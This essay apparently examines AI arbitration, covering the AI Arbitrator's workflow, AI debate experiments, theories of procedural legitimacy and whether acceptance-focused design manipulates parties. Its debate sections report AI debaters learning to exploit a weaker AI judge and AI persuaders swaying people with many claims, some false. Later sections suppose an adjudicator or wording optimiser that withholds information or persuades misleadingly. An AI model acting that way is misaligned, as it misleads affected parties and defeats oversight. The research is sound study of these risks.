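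Mondaq's article criticizes the association for publishing no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. The fee puts a rough limit on review time. An arbitrator who charged $400 an hour and received the entire $2,500 would be paid for about six hours. That may be plenty for a short contract and a few dozen emails, but not for a thousand pages of site records.

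The builders also want to handle more cases. McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* mentions a goal of ten times the present caseload capacity. The association could spread the work among its more than 5,000 arbitrators, so each case would not necessarily get a tenth of the attention it gets now. But Rossi also said the association wants to reduce "human touch points" as much as possible to make the process efficient.

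In *AI Arbitration*, an article on the website of Georgetown's law school, Gorer (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. She fears that arbitrators will end up checking conclusions instead of reaching their own. The workflow offers some protection, because the arbitrator edits the key issues before the system analyses them and so has to think about the case before seeing an answer. But the system proposes those issues. If it overlooked an argument that the owner had waived the need for a written order, the arbitrator would notice only if she had read the contractor's submission or the contractor had complained.

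The parties never see the draft that the arbitrator started from, so they cannot tell whether she rewrote it carefully or signed it quickly. Courts face a similar difficulty. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring errors. Experiments on human sign-off suggest that even a brief review makes a decision seem fair, so the parties' satisfaction would not show how much work the arbitrator did either.

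### The flaws of human arbitrators

McCormack answers many objections by asking, "As opposed to what?" Human judges get tired and hungry, she says, and higher courts often reverse them. She puts the rate of wrongful convictions at 3–5%, which she considers far too high. She also tells of a Michigan judge who accused her of making outrageous remarks at a forum she had not attended. When she phoned to tell him she hadn't been there, he insisted that she had.

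She is right that the AI Arbitrator should be compared with human arbitrators rather than with perfection. A system that was wrong in one case in ten would be an improvement if arbitrators were wrong in two in ten. But this comparison requires both error rates. Criminal convictions and appeal reversals are weak evidence of how often arbitrators misread construction contracts, and human mistakes alone don't show that the system makes fewer.

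The association relies on human arbitrators to catch the system's errors, but it also cites human error as a reason to use the system. Both positions can be right if people and software tend to make different mistakes. An arbitrator might spot an invented citation, and the software might find an email she overlooked. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the second check adds much less. Comparing drafts with final awards would show what the arbitrators changed, but someone would still have to judge whether the changes were improvements.

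The association also argues that human reasoning is hidden, whereas engineers can build an AI system to show its work. This helps anyone who audits the system. It helps the losing party less, because the association shows the system's analysis of her case to the arbitrator but not to her.

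## Verdicts on questions whose answers cannot be checked

Someone could measure how often the AI Arbitrator is wrong, because the contract and emails usually show who was right. Many other disputes have no answer that can be checked. Thibaut and Walker argued in their 1978 article *A Theory of Procedure* that disputes about facts need a different procedure from disputes about interests.

### Truth and justice as separate aims

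A procedure can aim at truth (getting the facts right) or at justice (dividing things fairly by a fair process). *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) explains that Thibaut and Walker matched truth to cognitive conflicts and justice to conflicts of interest. In a cognitive conflict, everyone gains from finding the correct answer, as when scientists disagree about what an experiment showed. In a conflict of interest, any solution gives one party more at the other's expense. Thibaut and Walker classed all civil and criminal litigation as conflicts of interest, even disputes over who committed a crime, because the state and the defendant want incompatible outcomes.

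For cognitive conflicts, Thibaut and Walker recommended an inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral decider controls the search for evidence, because one person following one plan is more likely to find the relevant facts and keep track of them. For conflicts of interest, they recommended an adversarial procedure, because the parties know their own circumstances best and can present them in full, although self-interested parties may also present them misleadingly. Thibaut and Walker accepted that risk, even though they recommended the inquisitorial procedure for finding the truth, because control over the evidence makes people think the dispute was fairly resolved.

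The early experiments had more mixed results. In one by Lind, Thibaut and Walker, advocates searched about as hard as neutral investigators but passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, so adversarial hearings gave the decider a more biased selection of facts. In another experiment, the outcomes of similar earlier cases influenced deciders who used an inquisitorial procedure but not those who heard an adversarial one. An adversarial hearing can therefore leave out facts and still correct a decider's prejudice. Dutch participants in one comparison, however, preferred the inquisitorial procedure and thought it fairer.

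Sevier disputes the claim that all lawsuits are conflicts of interest. In his experiments, members of the public thought "whodunit" murder cases were much more about truth than about justice. They were also more willing to regard a tribunal and its decision as legitimate when the procedure suited the dispute, for instance when an inquisitorial tribunal decided a factual question. Whether the contractor had a written order is a factual question, so an AI system that searched both parties' emails itself might win more acceptance than one that left the search to them. But Sevier measured what people thought of procedures, so his results don't show whether the system would search well.

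Thibaut and Walker thought facts mattered less in lawsuits than in science, partly because scientific findings guide later work, while nobody relies on a lawsuit's findings once the court has divided the money. This reason is weaker when an AI system decides, because a system that misreads a standard clause on written orders may repeat the error in every dispute over that clause.

For the rare disputes that involve both aims, they proposed two stages, one to establish the facts and one to divide what is at stake. Their article followed a decade of American proposals for a "science court" that would separate technical facts from politics. At a public hearing on the idea in 1976, critics doubted that anyone could separate objective facts from moral and political questions, and the same doubt applies to a two-stage procedure.

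### How AI debate is supposed to favour true answers

AI debate, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, uses an adversarial procedure for factual questions, which Thibaut and Walker advised against. It could still work, because a judge who cannot check a whole argument may be able to check the one point that the opponent attacks.

Suppose the contractor also claims delay costs, which she has added up in a spreadsheet of 1,000 lines. One debater defends her total and the other attacks it. The attacker identifies which half of the spreadsheet contains an error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds a single line remains, and the judge can compare it with an invoice. If the total is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, so a capable attacker can always find an error to show the judge unless every line is right.

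Debate could also reduce the problem of advocates who withhold facts, provided that both debaters have the whole file. If one debater leaves out an email that hurts its case, its opponent can use the omission against it. The judge then misses a fact only if neither debater finds it or thinks it worth mentioning.

This reasoning assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw and that the judge will recognise it. Some arguments, which researchers call obfuscated arguments, are so tangled that even a capable critic cannot say where they go wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 protocol meant to reduce this problem, and 2026 theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater could win if judges make systematic errors.

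### What judge-accuracy experiments found

In the first debate experiments, in 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about a text when they lacked full access to the information, as Carro and colleagues recount. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a source text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is right half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues added in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

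More recent experiments have tested people who already hold an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, and the human judges reached 70.1%.

Carro and colleagues tested judges on ten obscure scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which makes a person more likely to accept related false claims. Each judge first chose between a true and a false statement. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements, in three turns each of up to 100 words, and the judge chose again. Accuracy rose from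 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the judges' final accuracy was only 57.6%, and guessing between two statements would give about 50%. The published percentages imply that only about 90 people judged these debates, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so judges who discarded their first answers and tossed a coin would have gained almost nine percentage points on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can weaken mistaken beliefs than that it produces reliable verdicts.

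A weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When panels with little diversity deliberated, judges who held a minority view gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even though those with the right answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so several copies of one AI model may be a poor substitute for a mixed jury.

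The results for AI judges, which matter most for AI adjudication, were inconsistent. When Carro and colleagues did not assign the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but apparently lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant. A company therefore cannot cite debate's success with one AI judge as evidence about another, and it would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

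A judge's task can also get harder as the system it oversees becomes more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four contests in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four contests as the stronger system improved.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

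Developers train many AI systems on human approval. People compare answers, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If people cannot tell which answers are correct, the training rewards answers that seem correct. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a model of such training because, in consultancy, a judge hears one persuasive source and approves or rejects its answer.

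*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that when researchers varied the consultant's strength in 2024, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants but became less accurate. This can happen because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a weak consultant convinces the judge in 80% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. The judge then approves 60% of its answers and decides 70% of cases correctly. If a stronger consultant convinces the judge in 90% of the cases where it is right and 70% of those where it is wrong, approval rises to 80% and accuracy falls to 60%.

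The 2024 experiment compared different consultants, not one system before and after training, so it is only indirect evidence about training on approval. More direct evidence comes from a 2026 study, summarised by Carro and colleagues, in which Wells and colleagues trained AI debaters using the decisions of a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate training produced less of this exploitation than ordinary training on an AI's feedback did. Having an opponent seems to make it harder, but not impossible, to win approval with a bad answer.

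In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

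The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

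An AI adjudicator could use the same ability to persuade a losing party to accept its verdict. It could answer her objections at once with dozens of specific claims about the file, some of them false, and she might feel that she had learned a lot. She would have more reason to be sceptical than Hackenburg's participants did, because she has money at stake and knows the dispute. The AI systems' advantage over humans was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But she knows less about legal reasoning than about her own emails, so she may be easiest to persuade about the legal reasoning, which she is least able to check.

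When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline may be little help to someone who has only a few weeks to challenge a verdict.

These conversations had one persuader and no opponent. In an AI debate, two equally persuasive systems might cancel each other out, or the one that made more claims might win. Designers can limit this risk by keeping turns short, as Carro and colleagues did, but short turns also leave less room to explain a complicated truth.

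### Questions of value and strategy

All these accuracy tests depend on researchers knowing the right answer, but in some disputes nobody knows it. In a hypothetical example, two sisters inherit a bakery. The elder has worked there for ten years at low pay, and the younger once lent it $60,000. The elder wants to keep the business and open a second shop, while the younger wants to sell. They ask an AI judge to decide what should happen to the bakery and how much each sister should get.

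The size of the loan is a fact that bank records can settle. Whether a second shop would make more money than a sale is a question of strategy. It has an answer, but if the sisters sell, they will never see what the shop would have earned. How much ten years of work should count against a loan is a question of value. The sisters could agree on every fact and still disagree about it.

Some benefits of debate should carry over to all three questions. If one debater claims that the elder sister received generous overtime pay, the other can produce the payslips. A debater can also point out that a sales forecast assumes twice as many customers as the town has, or that its opponent counts one sister's unpaid work but not the other's. These corrections matter because people often reach bad judgements about value or strategy from false premises.

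The accuracy gains do not carry over so easily. Debate helped judges most when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, such as the contents of a hidden text. The debaters may know more about bakeries than the judge, but none of them knows what will happen with the second shop. Nor has anybody shown that AI debaters have better moral judgement than the sisters about what ten years' work deserves. A judge who becomes more confident after hearing both sides may be responding to the debaters' skill.

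*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studies debates on subjective questions, where neither the judges nor the debaters have access to a correct answer. The experimenters could not measure the judges' accuracy, so they studied persuasiveness. They found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. This could be useful on factual questions, because a well-informed model will often favour the truth, but it is a source of bias on questions of value. If the model tends to favour people who lend money over people who work for low pay, the younger sister's advocate may argue better than the elder's, even though both advocates had equal time and came from the same model.

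Experimenters can test parts of a verdict that cannot be checked as a whole, such as whether the judge understood the arguments or repeated a false claim. But a high score on these tests would not show that the judge gave the right weight to ten years of work.

### What legitimacy can rest on without an answer key

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that guarantees that result. For example, if several people should get equal shares of a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no guarantee. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no standard apart from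 the procedure. If people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever money each has at the end is fairly theirs, because there was no correct amount for anyone to win.

The contractor's case is like the criminal trial, because even a careful arbitrator could overlook a written order. The sisters' dispute is harder to classify because it contains different kinds of questions.

The builder of an AI judge might exploit this difficulty by arguing that there is no correct way to weigh work against a loan, so there is no accuracy to prove, and the most anyone can ask is that the sisters be satisfied with the hearing. The first half of this argument may be right. Many people think there are several reasonable ways to divide the bakery and no uniquely correct one.

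However, the reply covers much less than it seems to. It does not apply to the size of the loan, or to the second shop, where an answer exists even though nobody can check it. A forecast that the shop will fail can be wrong even if the sisters sell and never find out. Disputes over strategy therefore belong in the same category as the criminal trial, and they are worse because the builder cannot learn from its mistakes without feedback.

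The second half of the reply fails even for pure questions of value. Under pure proceduralism, only a procedure that is actually fair can justify a result. A roulette game on a weighted wheel is unfair even if the gamblers trust the wheel. Suppose the AI judge invites each sister to explain her contribution and then reaches its verdict without using what they wrote. The sisters would have sham voice. They might both feel heard, but the verdict would be unjustified because the judge did not carry out the procedure it offered them.

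A procedure can also be unfair unintentionally. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write each round simultaneously because earlier evidence suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second. They also swapped the order of the arguments. If an AI judge would give the bakery to whichever sister's statement came last, it treats them unfairly whether or not a correct division exists. A builder who relies on pure proceduralism doesn't have to prove that the verdicts are accurate, but still has to prove that the procedure is fair, which a survey of satisfied users does not show.

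### The coin-flip objection

The philosopher David Estlund argues that fairness alone cannot explain why people value a procedure such as democratic deliberation. If it could, they might as well toss a coin, which treats both sides equally. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (Peter, 2008) sets out this objection and Estlund's alternative, epistemic proceduralism. For Estlund, a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a procedure that people with any reasonable point of view could accept as better than chance at finding correct answers, and as the best such procedure or close to it. A wrong decision can still be legitimate, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person.

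A builder selling an AI judge to the sisters cannot also maintain that there is nothing to get right. A coin toss is free, takes a second and cannot favour lenders over workers. If the sisters would pay for the AI judge instead, they must expect it to respond to their reasons better than a coin would. That expectation assumes that some decisions fit the reasons better than others.

The builder could reply that the sisters object to the coin because it cannot hear them. But if they only wanted to be heard, the builder could let them talk to each other or to a counsellor before tossing the coin. If they would still object, they care about how the decision relates to what they said. The builder could also reply that questions of this kind may have no correct answers. Estlund acknowledges in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people doubt whether political questions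 have them. Even so, the sisters could rule out some decisions as worse than others, such as giving everything to a cousin who has never seen the bakery. Epistemic proceduralism has something to measure as long as some verdicts are better than others, even if none is best.

Peter responds to the coin differently. She thinks deliberation both selects an outcome and changes what people want and which options they consider. The elder sister might learn that the younger wants to sell only because she needs money for medical bills, and offer to repay the loan early. A coin toss could not produce that solution. A private interview with an AI judge might not produce it either, because the sisters never speak to each other.

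### Fairness to knowledge and criticism

In her own view, pure epistemic proceduralism, Peter keeps the interest in knowledge but drops the independent standard. She holds that a democratic decision is legitimate if the process that produced it is fair both politically and epistemically. Epistemic fairness concerns how people share and criticise claims to knowledge. In separate work, she argues that deliberating together can have epistemic value apart from the value of its outcome.

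For the epistemic conditions, she draws on the philosopher of science Helen Longino. People need public forums where they can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions. Both sides must respond to criticism, which Longino calls uptake. They also need public standards to appeal to, and nobody's opinions should count as better informed because of their wealth or power.

This view might appeal to the builder of an AI judge because it does not require accuracy figures. But its conditions are harder to satisfy than a party's wish to be heard. Sham voice fails the uptake requirement, since criticism that goes unread cannot change anything. Even sincere voice may not meet the conditions, because parties who use the AI Arbitrator cannot criticise a legal analysis they never see. Confidential awards also prevent outsiders from criticising the standards the system applies.

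Peter developed the view for democracies, where citizens can keep arguing after a vote and change the policy later. The sisters need a final decision, so criticism has to end at some point. An AI judge could still come closer to Peter's conditions by publishing the principles it uses to compare work with loans, showing both sisters a draft, and explaining how it dealt with each objection before making the decision final. But if it rejected every objection in every case, the sisters would have reason to suspect that the exchange was only for show.

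### Indirect evidence about uncheckable verdicts

Epistemic proceduralism requires evidence that a judge tends to decide well, but nobody can count its errors on questions without a known answer. The natural substitute is its accuracy on related questions that people can check. For the sisters, that might mean testing whether the judge reads loan records correctly and whether it predicted the profits of shops that did open.

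An experiment by Carro and colleagues shows why such evidence needs care. After some debates, they asked judges about a different claim within the same broad topic. A judge who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft might get a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). If an improvement is hard to demonstrate even on a related factual question, a builder should not assume that it extends to questions about values.

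Poor performance on related questions is more informative than good performance. An AI judge that misreads the loan records cannot weigh the loan properly, however good its moral judgement, but one that reads them perfectly might still weigh it badly, just as an excellent accountant might divide an inheritance unfairly. The judge's record on past shops is more relevant to the strategic question, but even those cases may differ, because owners usually open a second shop when the prospects look good. A judge that is accurate about those shops may be less accurate about ones that more cautious owners decided not to open.

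Thibaut and Walker's two-stage procedure would make the limits of the evidence clearer. The AI judge could first decide the size of the loan and the hours the elder sister worked, where its accuracy can be measured. The sisters could then choose someone to weigh these facts. Critics of the science court would point out that the stages overlap. The elder sister slept above the shop some evenings to start the ovens early, and deciding whether to count those evenings is partly deciding what she deserves. Even an imperfect separation would help, because it would prevent people from trusting the division of the bakery just because the AI judge was accurate about the records.

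### A judge that nobody authorised

The sisters at least asked for a decision. Suppose instead that the payment company holding the bakery's money sends their dispute to its own AI judge without asking either sister, and that the judge is fair and accurate.

Pure proceduralism gives this AI judge little support, because the gamblers in Rawls's example chose to bet. If someone takes a woman's savings and stakes them on a fair roulette wheel, the wheel's fairness does not justify her loss. Even if the AI judge treats the sisters equally, the company would still need a reason why they should be bound by its procedure.

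On Estlund's account, accuracy does not supply that reason either. As Peter quotes him, "no one could legitimately rule on the basis of wisdom" unless all reasonable citizens agreed to defer to that person's moral judgement. He rejects epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, even if some people do know best. By the same argument, excellent judgement alone would not give an AI judge legitimate authority.

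Raz's test of authority is more favourable to the AI judge, because a reliable enough judge could pass it without anyone's consent. The disagreement matters more for the division of the bakery than for the loan records. Most people would accept correction from a more reliable reader of bank statements without feeling they had given anything up. Letting a stranger decide what ten years of their life were worth is different, and Estlund objects to this sort of deference on moral questions.

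Courts also decide disputes without asking the defendant's permission, so individual consent cannot be the only source of authority. A court's authority comes from laws that citizens can debate and change. A legislature could authorise an AI judge in the same way, and Estlund and Peter would then examine whether the legislature's own procedure was legitimate. A payment company acting alone cannot give an AI judge this authority, even if it grants each sister a hearing. Peter argues that respecting people as agents means letting them help choose their shared arrangements, not just letting them speak within one that someone else has imposed.

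Some philosophers don't think legitimacy requires authorisation. Peter describes instrumentalists such as Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, who think that legitimacy depends on the quality of outcomes and that equal participation matters only as a means to good ones. They are writing about democracy, but by similar reasoning an AI judge that nobody chose could be legitimate if its verdicts were good enough. The company would then have to show that the verdicts were good, and it has no direct way to show this for the division of the bakery.

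## When designing for acceptance manipulates the parties

Even if two parties freely give an AI system the right to decide their dispute, the company that runs it can wrong them by how it gets the loser to accept the result. The usual charge is manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Their disagreement matters much more when everything the company tells the parties is true than when it lies about its hearings.

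### Four hearings

Suppose the contractor with the $40,000 drainage claim could take it to any of four services. Each uses an AI system and invites her to state her case, and she would lose at all of them.

One service offers a party a tested hearing, in which her statement can change the verdict and the company tells her how often independent reviewers have found its verdicts wrong. Another offers a late hearing, in which she can comment only after receiving the verdict and is told that her comments cannot change it. A third offers a sham hearing, in which the company promises to consider her statement but has already fixed the verdict and discards what she writes.

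In the last service, the software politely restates the claimant's case, corrects the summary when she objects, and uses the corrected version in its decision. Nothing it tells her is false, but the company has never measured how often its verdicts are right, and it doesn't tell her this. The company hopes that losing parties will accept its verdicts more readily if they feel heard.

### What makes influence manipulative

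Manipulation is usually distinguished from both coercion and rational persuasion, but not everything in between counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview.

Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that work without any thought, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do. The sham hearing would not count, because the contractor does think. She reasons that a decider who considered her statement and still ruled against her probably had good grounds. Her reasoning is sensible but starts from a false premise. But if any non-rational influence counted, ordinary good manners would be manipulation. The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a more useful account, in which the manipulator exploits a person's ability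 to respond to reasons in order to make her respond to them badly. On his account, the test is whether the company sets out to make the contractor reason worse about the award.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. *Interpersonal Manipulation* grants that it avoids the counterexamples that undermined its rivals but argues that it fails too. Noggle has since extended his account to pressure such as nagging, which he thinks works by getting people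 to act against their better judgement, though none of the four services uses nagging.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert in this sense if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. So the test is whether the contractor could easily find out what is influencing her.

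The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks people can manipulate each other openly. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, though she may see exactly what he is doing. On Klenk's account, someone manipulates a person when he wants her to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons for it, even if he believes such reasons exist. A car dealer who thinks a customer needs the car still manipulates her if he would have used the same sales talk even if it didn't show her why she needs it. For an AI adjudicator, the test is whether the company would have chosen a feature even if that feature gave parties no reason to accept the award.

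### Where the accounts agree

| | Worsens reasoning (Renzo) | Trickery (Noggle) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested hearing | No | No | No | No, unless the company cared only about acceptance |
| Late hearing | No, unless meant to distract her | No, unless meant to distract her | Only if the company conceals its purpose | Yes, if meant to prevent challenges |
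| Sham hearing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untested hearing | Only if meant to mislead | Depends on what the company believes | Depends on what must be hidden | Yes, if chosen only for acceptance |

The sham hearing is manipulative on every account. The company gives the contractor a false belief, hides the fact that would correct it, and relies on her to draw a reassuring conclusion. High accuracy would not excuse this. If 99% of the verdicts were right, she would have a very good reason to accept the award, but she would not learn it from the sham hearing. The company would still be leading her to do a sensible thing for a bad reason, which Renzo also counts as manipulation.

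At the tested hearing, her statement can have the effect the company says it can, and the error rate helps her decide whether to accept the award or check it. Having a say may still raise her hopes of winning, but the company does not need that illusion to persuade her to accept a loss.

A company could abuse even a tested hearing in small ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. Similarly, "right nine times in ten" may reassure losing parties more than "wrong one time in ten". Klenk's account also leaves the company's motives open to doubt. If it published its error rate only because the figure was flattering, and would otherwise have relied on a friendly tone, it did not care whether parties saw good reasons. The parties would still have little to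 complain about, because they saw good reasons anyway.

The late hearing involves no lie, but a loser who has vented her anger in the comment box may let the deadline for a challenge pass. If the company meant the box to distract her from challenging the award, it was directing her attention to the less useful response, which is trickery on Noggle's account. The box would also be manipulative by Klenk's test, since writing a comment shows her no reason to accept the award. But if the company only wants to learn from complaints, it is not trying to make her accept anything.

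Putting a link to the challenge form and the deadline beside the comment box would remove most of this worry. The notice also needs to be blunt, or losing parties may keep hoping that their comments will count.

### Polite, truthful and untested

The accounts of manipulation disagree about the untested hearing because the company has not lied and may sincerely believe in its product. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is a less extreme case because someone has tested it, although parties cannot see the results.

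The contractor probably relies on the shortcut that van den Bos and Lind describe, and takes a fair hearing as a sign of a trustworthy decider. People accept most of what they know on someone else's word, and it makes sense to rely on a sign that usually accompanies what it stands for. An arbitrator who restates a claim accurately must at least have read the file, and an accurate summary from software is some evidence that it processed the file correctly. But the software's warm tone is no evidence of this, because a company can make software more polite without making it better at reading contracts. A party who responds to both the summary and the tone will trust the award more than she should. On Renzo's account, however, this is manipulation only if the company intends to lead her astray, and a company that believes in its verdicts has no such intention.

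Noggle's account has a similar difficulty. Some of its defenders think manipulation depends on whether the influencer regards the belief as faulty. A director who thinks his system is excellent but has never tested it is then innocent, and remains so as long as he doesn't test it. If he tested it and learned that a third of the awards were wrong, continuing to hold the same hearings would be trickery. Other defenders think the belief must actually be faulty. On that version, the hearing is manipulative only if the system is unreliable, even though the company behaves the same way in either case.

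Noggle's account applies better to how confident the contractor becomes. The director knows he has no evidence of accuracy, and he expects a good hearing to make losers confident in the award. If he wants them to be more confident than the evidence justifies, he is aiming at a state of mind that is faulty by his own standards. The charge of trickery fails if he hasn't considered whether their confidence would be justified.

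On Susser and colleagues' account, it is hard to say what the company has hidden. The contractor can see the hearing and may know that it makes her feel better. She probably doesn't know that the company included it to raise acceptance, or that nobody has tested the verdicts. The missing test is especially hard to notice because companies rarely disclose that they haven't done a study. The untested hearing is manipulative if the company's purpose or the missing test counts as part of the influence, but not if only the hearing does.

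Klenk's account fits the complaint best, because under it the director's faith in his system does not excuse him. The company's measurements are good evidence of what it cared about. If it tried three versions of the summary screen and compared only how many losing parties complained, it would presumably have chosen the version with the fewest complaints, regardless of what that version revealed about the award. If it kept the summary because parties' corrections prevented wrong awards, it had a better reason. A lack of accuracy figures is not conclusive, because testing verdicts is slow and expensive and a new company may not have had time.

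The drawback of this account is that it makes much of ordinary commerce manipulative, including a shop assistant's smile. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. Parents often manipulate small children, and he suspects that this is usually permissible. So even if the untested hearing is manipulative in his sense, we need a further argument to show that it wrongs the contractor.

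One such argument draws on the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. A customer knows that a shop assistant wants to sell her something, so she can make allowances for the assistant's friendliness. A party goes to an adjudicator for a decision based on the merits, so she is less likely to suspect that someone chose the adjudicator's manner to keep her from objecting.

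The company could reply that every system must have some manner, and that nobody could prefer a rude one. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, argue similarly that a surgeon has to present the odds somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train who is competing for a job with another passenger. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes. Courtesy is more defensible than a shove because it does people good. But the contractor objects that the company tried to raise her confidence in the award without finding out whether that confidence was justified, not that the system was courteous.

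### Features that software selects

A company may also let software choose the features. Suppose a program tries different wordings for awards and keeps whichever leads to the fewest challenges. One version lists the emails the system searched when looking for a written order, and 12% of losers challenge the award. Another replaces the list with warm thanks for their patience, and only 5% do. The program keeps the second version, even though nobody at the company decided to withhold the list.

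If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, no one has manipulated the losers. Some philosophers accept this and say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. Others attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care. This resembles Marcia Baron's view that a person can manipulate others by being reckless about how he gets them to do what he wants. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes a version of Klenk's account in which a design's function matters even if nobody intended the outcome.

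Blaming careless designers fits this example well, because the company set the program's goal. The company asked for fewer challenges and put no limit on how the program could get them. It should have expected that leaving out information would sometimes reduce challenges, since a party who cannot see what the system searched has less to challenge.

### Telling the parties

A publicity test checks whether a feature would still raise acceptance if the parties knew why it was there and that nobody knew how accurate the system was. At the untested hearing, a notice might read: "We restate your claim partly because people who feel heard accept decisions more readily. We have not measured how often our decisions are right." Alan Strudler's description of manipulation suggests why this matters. He thinks a chain of events is manipulative if it "has the desired effect only because the person is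 unaware of that chain".

The sham hearing would almost certainly fail, because few people would write a careful statement after being told that the system would discard it. The late hearing already includes half of its notice, and part of its effect may well remain with the full notice, since the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment valued having a say even when it came late.

The closest evidence on the untested hearing comes from experiments that disclosed other things but did not tell participants that a feature was there to win their acceptance. Dietvorst and colleagues' study of forecasters and Wang and colleagues' study of job seekers suggest that people can like a feature while knowing about its limits or the system's errors. But in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's study, an AI label weakened a message's effect.

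The shortcut explanation of voice does not give a clear prediction either. A published error rate should make people rely less on the hearing, but a notice that nobody knows the rate gives them nothing to use instead of the hearing. The notice might make them more wary, or they might rely on the hearing as much as before because they have nothing else to go by.

An effect could therefore persist after the notice and still be a poor reason to accept the award. This fits Klenk's view, since the daughter in the New York example can see through her father and still give in. Klenk cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that some advertising manipulates people without deceiving them. Failing the test doesn't prove that a practice is wrong, either. A doctor who sits down to talk to a patient might seem insincere if she announced that patients find seated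 doctors more caring, but she does nothing wrong by sitting down.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a victim can end it just by noticing it, which shifts responsibility from the manipulator to the victim. A company could then put its notice on page 14 of the terms of service and blame the contractor for not reading it.

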